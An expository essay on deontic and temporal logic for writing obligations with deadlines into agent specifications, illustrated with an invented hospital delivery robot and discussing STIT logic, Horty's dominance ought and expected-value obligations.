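# Obligations with Deadlines in Agent Specifications, and the Difference between What Ought to Be and What an Agent Ought to Do

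## What a norm for an agent is made of

A norm is a standing rule about what someone ought to do or how things ought to be, such as "Whoever receives an invoice must pay within 30 days." Laws, contracts and house rules consist largely of norms, which people mostly apply without spelling out every detail. Designers who give norms to an artificial agent, a program or robot that chooses its own actions, must include enough detail for the agent to work out what it has to do, by when, and what follows if it fails.

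Most of the tools for this come from two branches of logic. Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Its central early figure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), was Georg Henrik von Wright, who published his system in 1951. Temporal logic deals with statements that are true at some times and false at others. Arthur Prior introduced it in the 1950s, largely to study philosophical puzzles about the future. In a 1977 paper, Amir Pnueli proposed the version that computer scientists use most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999). An obligation with a deadline needs both, since it concerns what ought to happen and when.

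### A delivery robot and its possible futures

Take an invented hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in an insulated box. The hospital gives it three norms:

- (a) bring a medicine within 30 minutes of a request;
- (b) keep the box below 8 °C until delivery;
- (c) stay out of the operating area.

To say exactly when the robot complies, a designer first needs a model of what can happen. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete for the purposes of the model. It includes where the robot is, what the box holds and how warm it is, which requests are open, and what time it is. If the designer leaves out the temperature, the model can't express norm (b). A *transition* is one step from a state to the next, labelled with the robot's action. If a step lasts a minute, "drive forward" might lead from the state at 14:00, with the robot at the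 pharmacy door, to the state at 14:01, with the robot in the corridor. A *trajectory* is a finite or infinite sequence of states and actions.

Suppose ward 6 requests a medicine at 14:00. The robot already has the medicine in its box, which is at 4 °C and warms by one degree every eight minutes. If the robot takes the main corridor, it arrives at 14:24 with the box at 7 °C and has complied with all three norms. If it goes through the operating area, it arrives at 14:16 with the box at 6 °C but has broken (c). If it waits for a busy lift, it arrives at 14:35 and has broken both (a), because the half hour ran out at 14:30, and (b), because the box reached 8 °C at 14:32.

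At 14:00 all three trajectories are still possible. Logicians draw such a situation as a tree, with a single line for the past, which nobody can change, and branches for the possible futures. They call each complete path through the tree a *history*. By 14:10 the robot is in the queue for the lift, and the history in which it arrives at 14:16 is no longer possible.

Temporal logic uses a few operators to describe a single trajectory. In the table, p and q stand for any statements about a state, and ¬ means "not".

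| In words | In symbols | True at a given moment of a trajectory if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p holds now and at every later state | G ¬in-operating-area |
| eventually p | F p | p holds now or at some later state | F delivered |
| next p | X p | p holds at the next state | X at-lift |
| p until q | p U q | q holds now or at some later state, and p holds at every state from now until then | cold U delivered |

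Textbooks also write □ for G, ◇ for F and ○ for X, which can mislead because □ is also the usual sign for "necessarily". Computer scientists usually include the present moment in G and F, as the table does, while philosophers usually include only later moments.

These formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. "Every request eventually leads to a delivery", or G(request → F delivered), is true of a trajectory on which the medicine arrives a year later, so it omits the 30-minute limit in norm (a). The formula cold U delivered is false of a trajectory on which the robot never delivers anything, even if the box stays cold forever, because the second condition of an "until" must eventually come true. A designer who wants norm (b) to concern only temperature must add the case in which the box stays cold forever, writing (cold U delivered) ∨ G cold, where ∨ means "or".

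To describe the whole tree, logicians add another letter in front: E for "on some branch from here" and A for "on every branch from here". Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, build their account of deadlines on a logic of this kind. At 14:00, EF delivered is true because at least one branch leads to a delivery. AF delivered is false if the robot breaks down for good before delivering on even one branch. Neither formula expresses an obligation. EF delivered means that delivery is possible and AF delivered that it is inevitable, but the robot may have a duty to deliver whether or not delivery is inevitable.

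### Why a norm must be breakable

A temporal formula divides trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A designer can use the formula as a hard constraint by removing the failing trajectories from the model. The formula works as a norm only if the designer instead keeps those trajectories and marks them as violations.

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, use databases to explain the difference between hard and soft constraints. One hard constraint is that a person's age never decreases, so a record in which it does is wrong. A library's rule that borrowers return books within three weeks is a soft constraint. Borrowers do keep books too long, and one purpose of a library system is to record when that happens.

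If the robot's designer makes norm (b) a hard constraint, the model contains no state with the box at 8 °C or above. When the sensor reads 8.4 °C, the software has no state to match the reading and may discard it as an error, and no rule about what to do with warm medicine can ever apply. Now suppose a flood closes the main corridor, leaving only the operating area and the slow lift, so every trajectory to the ward violates at least one of the three requirements. If all three are hard constraints, the planner finds no admissible way to deliver and returns nothing, while a patient waits. Treating them as norms lets the planner compare a late, warm delivery with a trip through the operating area.

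*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) includes in its definition of a normative multiagent system that agents can decide whether to follow the norms. A robot in such a system can therefore enter an operating area even if a norm forbids it. A hospital might reasonably prefer a locked door, which is a good solution where the barrier is cheap and reliable. Adding a hard constraint to the model is not equivalent to changing the building in this way, because it changes only the description, and someone can still leave the door open.

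### The parts of a norm and the obligations it creates

Meyer and colleagues write the library's rule in two lines. If person p borrows book b, then p ought to return b within three weeks. If p violates that duty, p ought to pay $2. The rule has five parts: a bearer (the borrower), a trigger (the borrowing), a required condition (the book is back), a deadline (three weeks) and a consequence (the fine). The robot's norms have the same parts once the designer has filled in what the hospital left out.

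| Part | Norm (a) | Norm (b) | Norm (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | the robot | the robot | the robot |
| Trigger | a ward's request | loading the medicine | switching the robot on |
| Required condition | the medicine is on the ward | the box is below 8 °C | the robot is outside the operating area |
| Deadline or period | 30 minutes after the request | until delivery | as long as the robot is in service |
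| Consequence | warn the ward of the delay | discard the medicine and fetch a fresh one | leave, and report for cleaning |

The hospital's wording did not specify any consequences or when the cooling in (b) has to begin. It also mixed two kinds of requirement, since (a) requires something to become true once, while (b) and (c) require something to stay true. Naming a bearer, as in the first row, is also a choice. If the hospital wrote "medicines should arrive within 30 minutes" without naming one, (a) would be a norm about what ought to be the case rather than what the robot ought to do.

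The consequence is usually another obligation. Dignum and colleagues note that sanctions are commonly defined as obligations conditional on a violation. A fine makes little sense for a robot, so the consequences in the table are to repair the damage or inform somebody.

A norm also differs from the obligations it creates. Norm (a) stands for as long as the hospital keeps it, while each request creates a separate *obligation instance* with its own ward and deadline. Dignum and colleagues give the example of rent, where the duty to pay before the end of the month returns every month as a different obligation. If ward 6 calls at 14:00 and ward 2 at 14:10, the robot has two instances, due at 14:30 and 14:40. If it reaches ward 6 at 14:33 and ward 2 at 14:38, it has violated the first and met the second. A specification with a single statement "delivered" cannot express this, and under it one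 delivery would settle both requests.

### Obligation and violation in logic

Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal account of obligation, uses possible worlds, which are all the ways things might be. A world is ideal if everything in it is as it should be. Op, "it is obligatory that p", is true if p is true in every ideal world. Something is permitted if it is true in at least one ideal world, and forbidden if it is true in none. The logic assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, so Op and O¬p are never both true, which means that obligations cannot conflict. Op does not imply p, because the actual world may not be ideal, so obligations can be violated. Some of the logic's theorems are odd. For example, every logical truth is obligatory, and a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it.

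Meyer and colleagues regard most of these oddities as harmless to a designer who reads O as "ideally". They make an exception for obligations that arise when someone has broken another obligation, and the consequence of a norm is exactly such an obligation. Roderick Chisholm published the classic puzzle in 1963. In the robot's case, let p be "the medicine arrives on time" and w "the robot sends a delay warning". Four ordinary statements might be:

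1. Op: the medicine ought to arrive on time.
2. O(p → ¬w): it ought to be that, if the medicine arrives on time, the robot sends no warning.
3. ¬p → Ow: if the medicine does not arrive on time, the robot ought to send a warning.
4. ¬p: the medicine does not arrive on time.

In standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply O¬w, while 3 and 4 imply Ow. The logic rules out having both, so the four statements are contradictory in it, even though any nurse would accept them. Rewriting 2 and 3 in the same form does not help, because one of the statements then follows from another and is redundant.

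Specifying times removes much of the trouble. The robot should send no warning before 14:30 and should send one from then on, so the two obligations don't conflict. Pigozzi and van der Torre grant that the puzzle disappears "in a way" once time is explicit, but point out that versions without a lapse of time remain. For example, under "Stay out of the operating area, but if you are in it, drive slowly", the robot has to drive slowly while it is violating the first obligation. For such cases logicians rank worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. Worlds where the robot is outside the area are best, those where it is inside and driving slowly come next, and those where it is inside and driving fast are worst. "If inside, drive slowly" is then true because the robot drives slowly in the best worlds where it is inside.

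Alan Ross Anderson took another route, and computer scientists have made heavy use of it. Anderson added to the ordinary logic of necessity one special proposition, s, which can be read as "some norm has been violated", and defined obligation through it:

Op = □(¬p → s)

On this definition, p is obligatory if its failure necessarily brings a violation. The only further assumption is that s is not itself necessary, so that a violation can be avoided. The definition looks circular as an analysis of what obligation *is* if "violated" just means that someone has failed in an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry and adds that the formal usefulness of the device does not depend on settling it. Meyer and colleagues apply the idea to actions. An action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state in which the violation proposition V is true, and obligatory if not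 performing it leads to such a state. V becomes true when the robot enters the operating area, and V can then trigger the duty to leave and report for cleaning.

A single V does not show which obligation the robot broke, or which of several robots broke it. Dignum and colleagues therefore give each agent *a* its own proposition, Viol(*a*), and consider adding a unique identifier for each obligation, so that a late delivery to ward 6 leaves a different mark from a late delivery to ward 2. But they note that unrelated identifiers would hide conflicts between duties, such as an obligation to pay a conference fee and a later prohibition, after budget cuts, on paying for any conference. Their remedy is to label each violation with the agent, required condition and deadline of the obligation behind it. This complicates the logic, because a violation is then no longer a simple proposition.

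### What an obligation is about and how long it lasts

Once O and the temporal operators are in one language, their order matters. Suppose the hospital adds that the robot must always be polite to patients. This could mean O(G polite), where the robot has an obligation now to be polite at every moment from now on. It could also mean G(O polite), where at every moment the robot has an obligation to be polite at that moment. "Always" describes the content of the obligation in the first formula and its duration in the second.

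The two readings differ once the robot violates the norm. Suppose the first reading takes effect at 14:00 and the robot insults a patient at 14:05. Nothing the robot does later can make it true that it has been polite since 14:00, so it can no longer meet its single obligation, and the formula gives it no reason to behave better at 14:06. On the second reading, the robot has broken the obligation of 14:05 and has a new one at 14:06. After ten insults, a log would show one violation on the first reading and ten on the second.

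The two formulas can also differ in truth value without any misconduct. If the hospital withdraws the rule at 18:00, then G(O polite) was false at 14:00, because the robot is not obliged to be polite at some later moment. O(G polite) may still have been true at 14:00, because the obligation in force at that time covered the whole future, even though it did not last.

"Eventually" behaves in the same way. O(F delivered) means that the robot is obliged now to deliver the medicine at some time. F(O delivered) means only that an obligation to have the medicine delivered will hold at some time, so the robot may have no duty at present. The content of norm (a) is a single event, the arrival of the medicine, but the obligation is in force from the request onwards, which on the corridor route means for 24 minutes. A designer who mistook that duration for content would require the medicine to be on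 the ward throughout those 24 minutes, and would record a violation at 14:00, before the robot had moved.

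## Deciding whether the norm says what ought to be or what an agent ought to do

"The robot must bring the medicine within 30 minutes" gives a particular agent a duty, but "Medicines should arrive within 30 minutes" does not. Many logics treat the first kind of norm as a special case of the second, reading "agent *a* ought to do A" as "it ought to be that *a* does A". A designer then needs only one operator, O, and mentions the robot in the statement that follows it. Philosophers call this the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, after Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, who also published the puzzle about broken obligations. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) stated the reduction precisely and argued that it is mistaken.

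A designer can adopt the reduction without noticing. A program applies it if it ranks the possible outcomes, picks the best one the robot might reach, and makes the first step towards that outcome the robot's duty. Such a program will sometimes give the robot bad instructions.

### Choices as sets of histories

To test the reduction, we need a way to write "the robot brings it about" that differs from "it happens". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced one in 1988, according to van Berkel (2023) in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*. Their logic of "sees to it that" (STIT) uses the branching tree of possible futures. A *moment* is a point in the tree where histories may divide. Since the future is open, a statement about it is true or false only relative to a moment and a history. At 14:00, "the medicine will arrive on time" is true on some histories and false on others.

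An agent's *choices* at a moment divide the histories passing through it into groups that do not overlap. By choosing, the agent confines the future to one group, but it cannot pick out a single history within the group. Suppose that at 14:00 the robot can take the corridor or wait for the lift:

| History | Robot's choice | What happens next | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | corridor | the way is clear | 14:24 |
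| h2 | corridor | a bed blocks the way | 14:33 |
| h3 | lift | the lift comes at once | 14:20 |
| h4 | lift | the lift is busy | 14:35 |

The robot *sees to it that* p if p is true on every history in the group it has chosen. On h1 the medicine arrives on time, but the robot has not seen to that, because h2 belongs to the same choice. The robot has only seen to it that the medicine goes by the corridor. An agent is *able* to see to it that p if at least one of its choices guarantees p. Here the robot is not able to see to it that the medicine arrives by 14:30.

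Under this definition, every agent sees to it that two and two make four, because that is true on all histories. The stricter "deliberative" version also requires that p be avoidable at the moment of choice. Horty mostly uses the simpler version.

Both versions set a high standard for agency. McNamara's review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty* illustrates this with someone who aims a gun at a person, fires and hits. A gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, but none did. Because no choice guaranteed the hit, on either version the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit, which McNamara compares to "getting away with murder". The operator is therefore useful for stating what an agent can promise, but poorly suited to deciding what it is responsible for.

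### A gamble that breaks the reduction

Horty gives every history a value. It ought to be that p if p is true on the best histories through the present moment. If what an agent ought to do is reduced to what ought to be, an agent ought to see to it that p when, on the best histories, the agent makes a choice that guarantees p.

This works well in some cases, such as an example in Ruhr University Bochum's teaching notes, *Session 10*, in which an athlete named Albert may win a medal. If Albert does his best, the outcome is worth 8 if he wins and at least 5 if he does not, while a half-hearted effort is worth 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins on the best history. But it is not true that he ought to see to it that he wins, because none of his choices guarantees the medal. He ought to see to it that he does his best.

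The operator also helps answer an objection by Peter Geach. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. The reduction therefore seems to imply that if Fred ought to dance with Ginger, she ought to dance with him. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different statements, so one can be obligatory without the other. McNamara finds this reply a little odd, since Fred can hardly guarantee a dance that Ginger is able to refuse.

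The reduction fails on a simple bet. An agent has $5 and can gamble it (choice K1) or keep it (choice K2). If it gambles and wins, it ends up with $10, and if it loses, with nothing. Money is all that matters, and nobody has stated the odds. Pigozzi and van der Torre draw the situation with four histories:

| History | Choice | Bet comes off? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K1, gamble | yes | 10 |
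| h2 | K1, gamble | no | 0 |
| h3 | K2, keep the money | yes | 5 |
| h4 | K2, keep the money | no | 5 |

The agent gambles on the best history, h1, and its choice guarantees that it gambles, since it also gambles on h2. So it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles, and by the reduction the agent ought to gamble. The conclusion would be the same if the chance of winning were one in a million. A delivery robot that worked this way would always try a shortcut through a door that is usually locked, as long as the shortcut is the fastest route when the door is open.

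Pigozzi and van der Torre explain the failure by noting that what ought to be depends on a ranking of single histories, whereas an agent chooses a set of histories. An ought for agents therefore requires a ranking of sets. In the simplest version of Horty's proposal, one choice is better than another if each of its histories is at least as good as every history of the other, and not the other way round. Gambling and keeping the money are incomparable under this definition, because gambling can yield 0 or 10, and keeping the money yields 5.

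A refinement compares choices separately for each thing that other agents might do at the same time. Suppose a nurse may or may not open a side door as the robot sets out. If the door opens, the corridor is worth 10 and the lift 8. If it stays shut, the corridor is worth 4 and the lift 3. In the simple version the two choices are incomparable, because the corridor's worst outcome, 4, is worse than the lift's best, 8. In the refinement the corridor *dominates* the lift, because it is better whatever the nurse does. The refinement still does not rank gambling against not gambling, even if the coin counts as another agent, because gambling is better if the coin lands one way and worse if it lands the other.

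A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p. This is the *dominance ought*, a form of which appeared earlier in *Agency and obligation* (1996). In the bet, both choices are optimal, but one guarantees gambling and the other guarantees not gambling, so the agent has no obligation to do either.

McNamara notes that the argument against the reduction relies on a disputed principle, that whatever is necessary for what ought to be also ought to be. It ought to be that the agent wins, and winning requires gambling, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. The same principle turns a duty to mail a letter into an odd duty to mail it or burn it. A defender of the reduction could reply that the principle is false of what ought to be, in which case the gambling example would not refute the reduction. But a program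 that derives duties from the best reachable history has the principle built in, so its designer cannot use this defence.

### When the odds are known

If the chance of winning is p, gambling is worth 10p dollars on average and keeping the money is worth 5 dollars. An *expected-value ought* requires the choice with the highest average value.

| Chance of winning | Gambling, on average | Keeping the money | Reduction | Dominance ought | Expected-value ought |
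|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | unknown | 5 | gamble | no obligation | cannot be applied |
| 40% | 4 | 5 | gamble | no obligation | keep the money |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | gamble | no obligation | a tie |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | gamble | no obligation | gamble |

Horty avoids expected value because, as McNamara reports, he thinks probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other agents' choices. Expected value also requires numerical values for the outcomes, not just a ranking. If the prize is worth 8 instead of 10, the ranking stays the same, but with a 60 per cent chance of winning, gambling averages 4.8 and the obligation reverses. A hospital that wants its robot to use expected value has to decide how many late deliveries are as bad as one collision.

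The dominance ought avoids these demands, but it often yields no obligation. McNamara gives the example of someone who needs to drive to an appointment. At every junction another driver could run a red light and kill them, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and they have no obligation to keep the appointment. Similarly, as long as somebody could step in front of a delivery robot, setting off does not dominate staying in its charging dock, and it never has to deliver anything. *Decisions in Branching Time* (Bartha, 2014) also describes dominance reasoning as a relatively weak decision theory and defines stronger oughts within the same framework.

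Dominance is still useful as a first filter. If one choice is at least as good as another whatever the other agents do, its average outcome is at least as good under any probabilities for their actions, provided those probabilities do not depend on the choice. The designer can discard dominated choices before estimating any probabilities. To choose among the rest, a robot that has to act needs either probabilities or a rule that works without them, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

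*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents deontic action model logic, an expected-value logic. It starts from the situations that an agent considers possible, each with a number for its desirability. For each available action, the agent works out which situations would remain possible and averages their values. The agent ought to perform an action, under a condition φ, if φ is true after the action and no alternative has a higher average.

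The main example is a well-known puzzle about ten miners, all trapped in shaft A or all in shaft B. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one saves none. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and nine survive. Blocking either shaft saves five on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

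The branching tree gives a different answer because it represents what is still undecided but not the agent's ignorance. The miners are already in one of the shafts. If they are in shaft A, they are there on every history from now on. Blocking shaft A then saves ten, which dominates the alternatives, so by the dominance ought the rescuers ought to block it. But they cannot find this out, and a norm meant to guide an agent has to take account of what the agent knows.

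Cignarale's second example shows how one agent's knowledge can give another agent a duty. A doctor, Alice, can choose between two drugs. The first works almost every time, unless the patient has an allergy, in which case it never works. The second works in 40 per cent of patients, with or without the allergy. Alice does not know that her patient has the allergy. Given what she knows, the first drug averages 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first, even though it will not work. If she knew about the allergy, the averages would be 0 and 40, and she ought to give the second. Her colleague Bethany does know about the allergy, and in the logic she therefore has a duty to tell Alice.

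The figure of 50 depends on treating every situation as equally likely, as the logic does throughout. If seven patients in ten had the allergy, the first drug would average 30 and Alice's obligation would change. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. A designer can imitate them by adding situations. If the gambler wins in three situations and loses in two, gambling averages 30/5 = 6, which is the correct value for a 60 per cent chance of winning.

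Ties are a more practical problem. At even odds both choices in the bet have the highest average, so by Cignarale's definition the agent ought to gamble and also ought to keep the money. Cignarale accepts that an agent can have several obligations at once and does not try to reconcile them. A monitor using this definition would report a violation whatever the agent did. The designer can avoid this by adding the last step of the dominance ought, which requires only what *every* best choice guarantees, so that in a tie the agent may do either.

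Some philosophers reject expected value for decisions that an agent faces only once or rarely. *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* argues that in such cases we cannot know what we ought to do. The objection matters less for a robot that chooses between corridor and lift forty times a day, because its results over a month will roughly match the average. It matters more for a rare decision, such as whether to carry a vital medicine through a smoke-filled corridor.

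### What "ought" connects

The logics above differ in what they let a designer write after "ought", and philosophers disagree about what belongs there. *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (Schroeder 2010) introduces the dispute with the example of Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance and now needs expensive treatment. In one sense, Larry ought to win the lottery, because he deserves to. But if Larry asked a friend what he ought to do, the friend could not sensibly answer "win the lottery".

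Schroeder calls the "ought" in what ought to be *evaluative* and the "ought" in what an agent ought to do *deliberative*. The deliberative "ought" is the one that matters directly for advice and settles what to do. It implies that the agent can do the thing and is accountable for not doing it, and it is closer to obligation. A designer who writes a duty for a robot normally wants an "ought" with all these properties.

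One tradition, which Schroeder traces to Chisholm, Bernard Williams and the linguist Angelika Kratzer, recognises only one "ought", an operator on propositions (what complete statements express, such as that Larry wins). Williams begins with "Someone ought to tell the boss", which can mean that it ought to be that someone or other tells the boss, or that there is a particular person who ought to. He explains the difference by the order of "someone" and "ought", so he doesn't need a second meaning of "ought". Schroeder replies that the second reading is itself ambiguous. It can mean that it would be good if that particular person told the boss, or it can be advice to her, and word order does not explain that difference.

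Horty and Belnap defend the single "ought" in another way, by locating the ambiguity in the rest of the sentence. "Larry wins" can report something Larry does or something that happens to him, and "sees to it that" expresses this difference. Schroeder objects by comparing "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" with "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill". Bill does the kissing in both, so if the ambiguity were in the rest of the sentence, both should have the same readings. Yet only the first can serve as advice to Bill. Schroeder concludes that the deliberative "ought" attaches to whoever is its grammatical subject. Joanna Klimczyk has since defended the Horty-Belnap view, arguing that Schroeder's central arguments are defective and misidentify what is special about the deliberative "ought".

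John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood accept a separate deliberative "ought" and treat it as a relation between an agent and a proposition. Broome imagines a parish in which Father Murphy has the job of baptising everyone, including Colleen, who would be better off if the holier Father O'Grady did it. Plausibly, Father Murphy ought to baptise Colleen, and she ought to see to it that Father O'Grady does it instead. If both statements were about what ought to be, they would imply that two incompatible things ought to be the case, but attaching each "ought" to its own agent removes the contradiction.

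That argument shows only that "ought" needs an agent. To show that it also needs a proposition, Broome's early work relied on grammar. "Jon wants to get rich" has the same structure as "Jon wants Mary to get rich", where the wish concerns a whole proposition, and "Jon ought to get rich" looks similar. But nobody can say "Jon ought Mary to get rich", and Schroeder thinks this is because it would make no sense. If "ought" relates agents to propositions, we should be able to ask whether *you* ought that *I* exercise daily. Broome answers that the question sounds senseless only because it is ungrammatical. Schroeder replies that "Jon hopes Mary to get rich" is also ungrammatical, yet everyone understands it.

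Schroeder holds that the deliberative "ought" relates an agent to an action. One advantage of this view is that an obligation to act need not extend to the action's side effects. If a bomber pilot ought to destroy a munitions factory, and the bomb will unavoidably destroy a school as well, it does not follow that the pilot ought, in the deliberative sense, to destroy the school. In most "sees to it that" logics, however, if the robot ought to deliver at night and every delivery wakes the patient, then the robot ought to see to it that the patient wakes. This result is harmless while the robot only checks its choices against the formula. But if its planner adopts every obligation as a goal, the robot may wake a patient who has slept through the delivery.

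The main difficulty for the view is that some duties do not seem to be about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Complements* reports that Belnap provisionally defends a rule that every obligation must be about something an agent does. McNamara objects that people are sometimes obliged to *be* a certain way, for example to be in their office, and suggests that duties to act are a special case of duties to be a certain way. Schroeder can accommodate the office example because he uses "action" in a very broad sense that includes any property over which an agent has the right kind of control.

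For a designer, the last two views differ little. Schroeder has no trouble understanding the claim that Jon ought to *make it the case* that Mary gets rich. A language can therefore safely allow "the robot ought that p" if this always means "the robot ought to see to it that p".

### Joining time, agency and obligation

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) builds that conversion into its logic. Time proceeds in numbered steps. At every step each agent has a set of possible actions, at least one of which the model marks as allowed. Each agent *i* has its own operator Oᵢ, and Oᵢp is true if p holds on every history in which *i* now performs an allowed action. In the table, [i]p means "*i* sees to it that p", and □p means that p is true on every history through the present moment.

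| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| □p → Oᵢp | whatever is already settled counts as obligatory |
| Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬p | an agent's obligations do not conflict |
| Oᵢp → Oᵢ[i]p | if *i* ought that p, then *i* ought to see to it that p |
| Oᵢp → □Oᵢp | what *i* ought to do now does not depend on what anyone does now |

The first axiom has a strange consequence for a late robot. If the medicine is not on the ward at 14:31, it is settled that it did not arrive by 14:30, so the robot "ought" to have it arrive late. McNamara makes a similar complaint about Horty's ought-to-be, under which nothing ought to be the case unless it is still possible. It is too late to save some starving children, but it still ought not to be that they die. A specification in such a logic needs a separate record of the violation, because the obligation no longer holds by the time anyone checks.

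The axioms also rule out conflicts between different agents. Suppose Father Murphy has an obligation that he baptises Colleen, and Colleen has an obligation that he does not. By the third axiom, each ought to see to it that their own obligation is met, and the first two axioms together ensure that each can. Rong and Ding also assume, as is usual in these logics, that every combination of simultaneous choices is possible. Both could then succeed at once, so Father Murphy would both baptise Colleen and not baptise her, which is a contradiction. Horty's dominance ought excludes such conflicts as well. If a hospital gives two robots incompatible orders, its rulebook is therefore contradictory in this logic. This is useful for finding mistakes, but it makes the logic unsuitable for describing organisations in which people really have opposing duties.

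The temporal operators can express duties that change over time. Rong and Ding give the example of a borrower who has to pay interest every year until repaying the loan, which combines an obligation with "until". For a fixed deadline, they suggest repeating the operator "next". However, "sees to it that" concerns only the present choice. If a robot that sets off at 14:00 can still turn back at 14:05, its choice at 14:00 does not guarantee delivery by 14:30, so the formula "the robot ought to see to it that the medicine arrives within 30 steps" is false at 14:00. Moving the duty to 14:29 does not help, because a robot still in the pharmacy at that time can no longer deliver on time, and in this logic nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Horty's oughts over strategies, which cover a whole series of choices, are one way to avoid the problem at 14:00.

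Rong and Ding's central result is that their axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all the models follows from them, and that the logic is decidable. A program can therefore check whether any finite set of norms in this language is consistent. Their procedure may have to search models whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the norms, which is far too slow for a long rulebook, although they call this a very rough upper bound. Yuko Murakami proved completeness and decidability for the dominance ought in 2005, and van Berkel presents a complete logic that adds time. Rong and Ding's version has "next" and "until", the operators that computer scientists use to specify systems. The designer still has to supply the reasons why some actions are allowed and others are not, and an account of how a duty persists from one step to the next, because the logic includes neither.

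### Testing a norm before writing it down

A designer can begin by asking who is responsible for meeting the norm. There may be no single answer for "Medicines should arrive within 30 minutes", because the pharmacy, the robot and the lift engineers all contribute. In that case, it is better to keep the norm as a statement of what ought to be and derive separate duties from it for each of them. If the designer assigned the whole norm to the robot just because it is the part with software, the robot would be responsible for delays caused by the lifts.

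The designer next needs to establish what the bearer controls. If none of the robot's choices guarantees that the medicine arrives by 14:30, the robot cannot have a duty to see to it that the medicine arrives by then under "sees to it that" logic. The designer can instead require actions the robot controls, such as leaving within two minutes of a request and taking the route with the best chance of arriving on time. If nobody can estimate the chances, the designer can at least rule out dominated routes.

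We must still decide who is responsible when the required state fails to come about through luck or someone else's act. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example of Horty's in which two drivers meet on a one-lane road. The drivers cannot communicate, and they avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves. Under the dominance "ought", neither driver has a duty to swerve or to stay on the road, so neither is to blame for a crash. A backward-looking "ought" takes the other driver's action as given, so a driver in a hospital bed can truly say "I ought to have swerved." An investigator may want this backward-looking judgement, but a robot cannot use it when choosing what to do. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor need a shared rule, such as "keep right".

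The shooting example warns against the opposite mistake. If a robot answers only for what its choices guarantee, it never answers for a risk. A robot that parks a box of medicine beside a radiator has not seen to it that the medicine spoils, since the heating might have stayed off. The norm should therefore forbid the risky choice itself. For norm (a), the answers might look like this:

| Why the medicine was late | Did the robot do its part? | Who answers |
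|---|---|---|
| The robot waited for a busy lift although the corridor was clear | no | the robot's operator |
| A ceiling panel fell and blocked the corridor | yes | nobody, if the hospital had maintained the ceiling |
| A porter left a trolley across the corridor, against the rules | yes | the porter |
| Two robots blocked each other | yes, both | whoever should have given them a rule for passing |

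In all four cases the ward needs to know that its medicine is late. The duty to send a warning should therefore depend on the state in which the medicine has not arrived, whether or not the robot is at fault.

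## Choosing to constrain actions, states or whole trajectories

The delivery robot's duty to send a warning depends on a state, that the medicine has not arrived, while its duty to take the best route concerns its actions. After deciding who bears a norm, a designer must also decide whether the norm classifies actions, states or whole trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable.

| The norm constrains | Formally, the designer marks | Example |
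|---|---|---|
| actions | a set of transitions, usually all those labelled with a certain action | do not open the box on the way |
| states | a set of states | the box is below 8 °C |
| trajectories | a set of trajectories | no transfer of morphine without earlier approval by a pharmacist |

Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States*, link norms on actions with what agents ought to do and norms on states with what ought to be. In their university examples, "Teachers must not disclose a student's file" is about an act, while "a doctoral student's main supervisor must hold a permanent post" is about a state. Criminal law also prohibits some states, such as being in possession of certain drugs, although it supposedly deals only with acts. The match is rough, though, because "The robot ought to see to it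 that the box stays cold" gives an agent a duty about a state. The designer therefore has to choose separately whether a norm constrains an action or a state and whether it gives an agent a duty.

### Norms on actions

Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on the 1988 logic that defines forbidden actions through the violation proposition V:

forbidden(α) = [α]V

The square brackets come from dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. Here they contain an action rather than an agent, and [α]V means that V is true after every possible performance of α. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

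With this definition a program can work out the status of a plan from its steps. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the main rules are:

| Plan | Status |
|---|---|
| α, then β | forbidden exactly if, after α, β is forbidden |
| a choice between α and β | forbidden exactly if both are forbidden |
| α and β at the same time | forbidden if at least one of them is forbidden |
| α, then β | obligatory exactly if α is obligatory and, after α, β is obligatory |

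The difficult part is defining what counts as "not doing" a sequence of actions. A robot can fail to fetch and then deliver a medicine by not fetching it, or by fetching it and not delivering it. Meyer's logic counts both as not doing the sequence, but this makes the full theory so complicated that later work often allows "not" only in front of single actions. The logic is also purely hypothetical. It can express what would follow if the robot entered the operating area, but not that the robot has entered it, so it is better suited to planning actions than to recording them.

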